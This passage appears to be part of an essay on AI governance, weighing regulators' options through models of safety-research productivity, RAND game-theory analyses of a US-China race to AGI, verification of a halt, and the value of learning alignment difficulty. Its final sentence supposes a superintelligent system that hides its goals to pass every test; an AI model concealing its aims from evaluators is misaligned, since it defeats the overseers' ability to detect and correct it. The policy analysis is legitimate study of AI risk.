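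In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay progress by no more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. Without safety research, the most capable model would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute devoted to safety, so the research takes about 17 months. A full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, so the regulator has 30 months including the delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator can't keep both promises under any rule.

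Better evidence about productivity would also reduce how much customers lose to safety research. If a regulator could rule out productivity below 69% of Gan's assumed value, it could keep both promises by having labs do safety research first and then resume, but customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If it could rule out anything below 100%, they would lose about 4%.

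If safety research achieved nothing, a rule that held capability research to 7.7% of compute would lengthen takeoff from 18 to 30 months but raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. The "very hard" row of the map therefore needs splitting by whether safety research is productive. If it is, a pause of a year or two may be enough; otherwise, only a ban with no end date would help much.

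### RAND's model of the race

Beliefs about danger also affect whether rivals race at all. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two countries that each choose a normal pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of being first falls from one-half to x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. Each country will accelerate whatever its rival does if

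(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. If A is 100, B is 40 and x is 20%, that gain is 18.

| Shared cost c | Both keep a normal pace | Accelerating alone | Being left behind | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 78 | 42 | 60 |
| 30 | 70 | 58 | 22 | 40 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, and both end up with 60 instead of 70, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, neither wants to accelerate alone, but each will accelerate if it expects the other to. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 60% sure that its rival will. If the cost rose to 60, 30% would be enough, so countries that think the race is more dangerous need less trust to stay out of it.

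All three unknowns affect the left side of the inequality. A longer lead or a faster takeoff can change the reward for being first and the chance of winning it, and strong defenses raise B because the loser can protect itself. Alignment difficulty mainly affects c, which is probably the number most likely to settle the comparison because estimates of the danger range from 5% to 75%.

Both countries have to believe in that danger, though. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries' estimates match. If Washington put the cost at 30 and Beijing put it at 10, Beijing would accelerate and Washington would follow. A secret American finding that alignment is hard would therefore do little to stop a race. Publishing the evidence, or producing it jointly with Chinese researchers, would do more.

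In a repeated version, the countries choose a pace and earn returns each year until AGI arrives. With a cost of 10 and a 50% chance of AGI each year, a country has to earn 8 points a year more by keeping a normal pace than by accelerating alone for restraint to last. With a 10% chance, the required difference is only 0.9 points. Longer timelines make restraint easier to sustain.

In the model, a normal pace adds no catastrophic risk, and countries can't choose to stop. But if alignment is hard at any speed, agreeing not to accelerate wouldn't be enough.

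A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic about cooperation but also finds that danger can encourage it. In the paper's basic game, the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. The prospect of new superweapons or a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Adding existential risks that build up over time can create conditions for cooperation.

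### Can anyone verify a halt, and would anyone agree to one?

Even if two governments are both frightened, each needs some way to know that the other has stopped. Ord told Robert Wiblin in an interview that verification is the key obstacle to an agreement, but that people dismiss it too quickly. He suggested chips that report their location, physical inspections and matched reductions in compute.

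How hard a halt is to verify depends on what it allows. If all chips must serve customers, inspectors only have to check that nobody is using them to train or improve models. If labs may continue safety research, inspectors also have to distinguish it from capability research, which is harder. But in Gan's model, safety knowledge grows more than four times as fast when the freed chips go to safety research, so the halt that is easiest to verify achieves much less.

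Verification cost can rule out an agreement by itself, as it did in *Agreements Have a Clock* when Gan doubled the cost of monitoring. It is also the easiest of these unknowns to study. Engineers can build monitoring equipment, install it in a working data center and pay a skilled team to try to cheat. That would reveal the cost and help lower it. In the moratorium example, raising the chance of success from 20% to 50% cuts the required probability of hard alignment from 64% to 38%.

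Political will is harder to study because a single event could transform it. Ord thinks today's skeptics wrongly assume that the dangers will stay abstract. If progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the threat visible. But in a takeoff where AI advances quickly inside laboratories and the economy adopts it slowly, outsiders may see little before it is too late. A halt could therefore be least likely in the kind of takeoff that most needs one. Alarm can also push governments away from a halt. In Predd and colleagues' war game, some players favored aggressive responses that would have required bypassing normal government procedures.

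### What the three are worth once alignment is known

Suppose we add alignment difficulty to the earlier example with four strategies, and alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Racing, diffusing and the defensive strategy each lose 15 points if it is hard and gain 15 if it is easy, while halting is unaffected. Learning which is true would be worth 7.0 points, slightly more than the 6.5 for takeoff speed. Knowing this would also change how much it is worth to learn the other unknowns.

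| Fact learned for certain | Alignment unknown | Alignment known to be hard | Alignment known to be easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 6.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Offense–defense balance | 5.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Lead | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

If alignment is hard, the government should halt no matter what it learns about any one of the three. If alignment is easy, halting is rarely attractive, so takeoff speed drops from first place to last and the size of the lead becomes the most useful thing to learn. The 15 points are invented, and alignment difficulty ranks first only if its effect is above 14 points. But even a smaller effect could reorder the other three.

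The result also requires that halting be possible. Otherwise, alignment difficulty would raise or lower the value of all the remaining strategies equally, so learning it wouldn't help a government choose among them. A government should therefore find out early whether it could verify a halt, because this determines how much it gains from studying alignment and takeoff speed.

Timelines are easier to study than takeoff speed because every new AI model provides evidence, but forecasts still vary widely. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), Lifland's 80% range for the full automation of coding ran from mid-2027 to 2085, which would cover every column of the map. Improvements to the group's forecasting model had recently shifted its forecasts by three to five years, more than new data had.

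One advantage of studying alignment difficulty is that developers release new models every few months, so researchers can develop a safety method on one model and test whether it still works on the next. Repeating this would show how quickly safety research reduces the danger and how much of the protection carries over to new models, which Gan thinks are the two things regulators most need to measure. In the example, evidence about alignment would have to be right about 69% of the time to match the 2.3 points from good evidence on the lead. That accuracy seems achievable for the next generation of models but is much less likely for superintelligence, because a system that had learned to hide its goals could pass every test.
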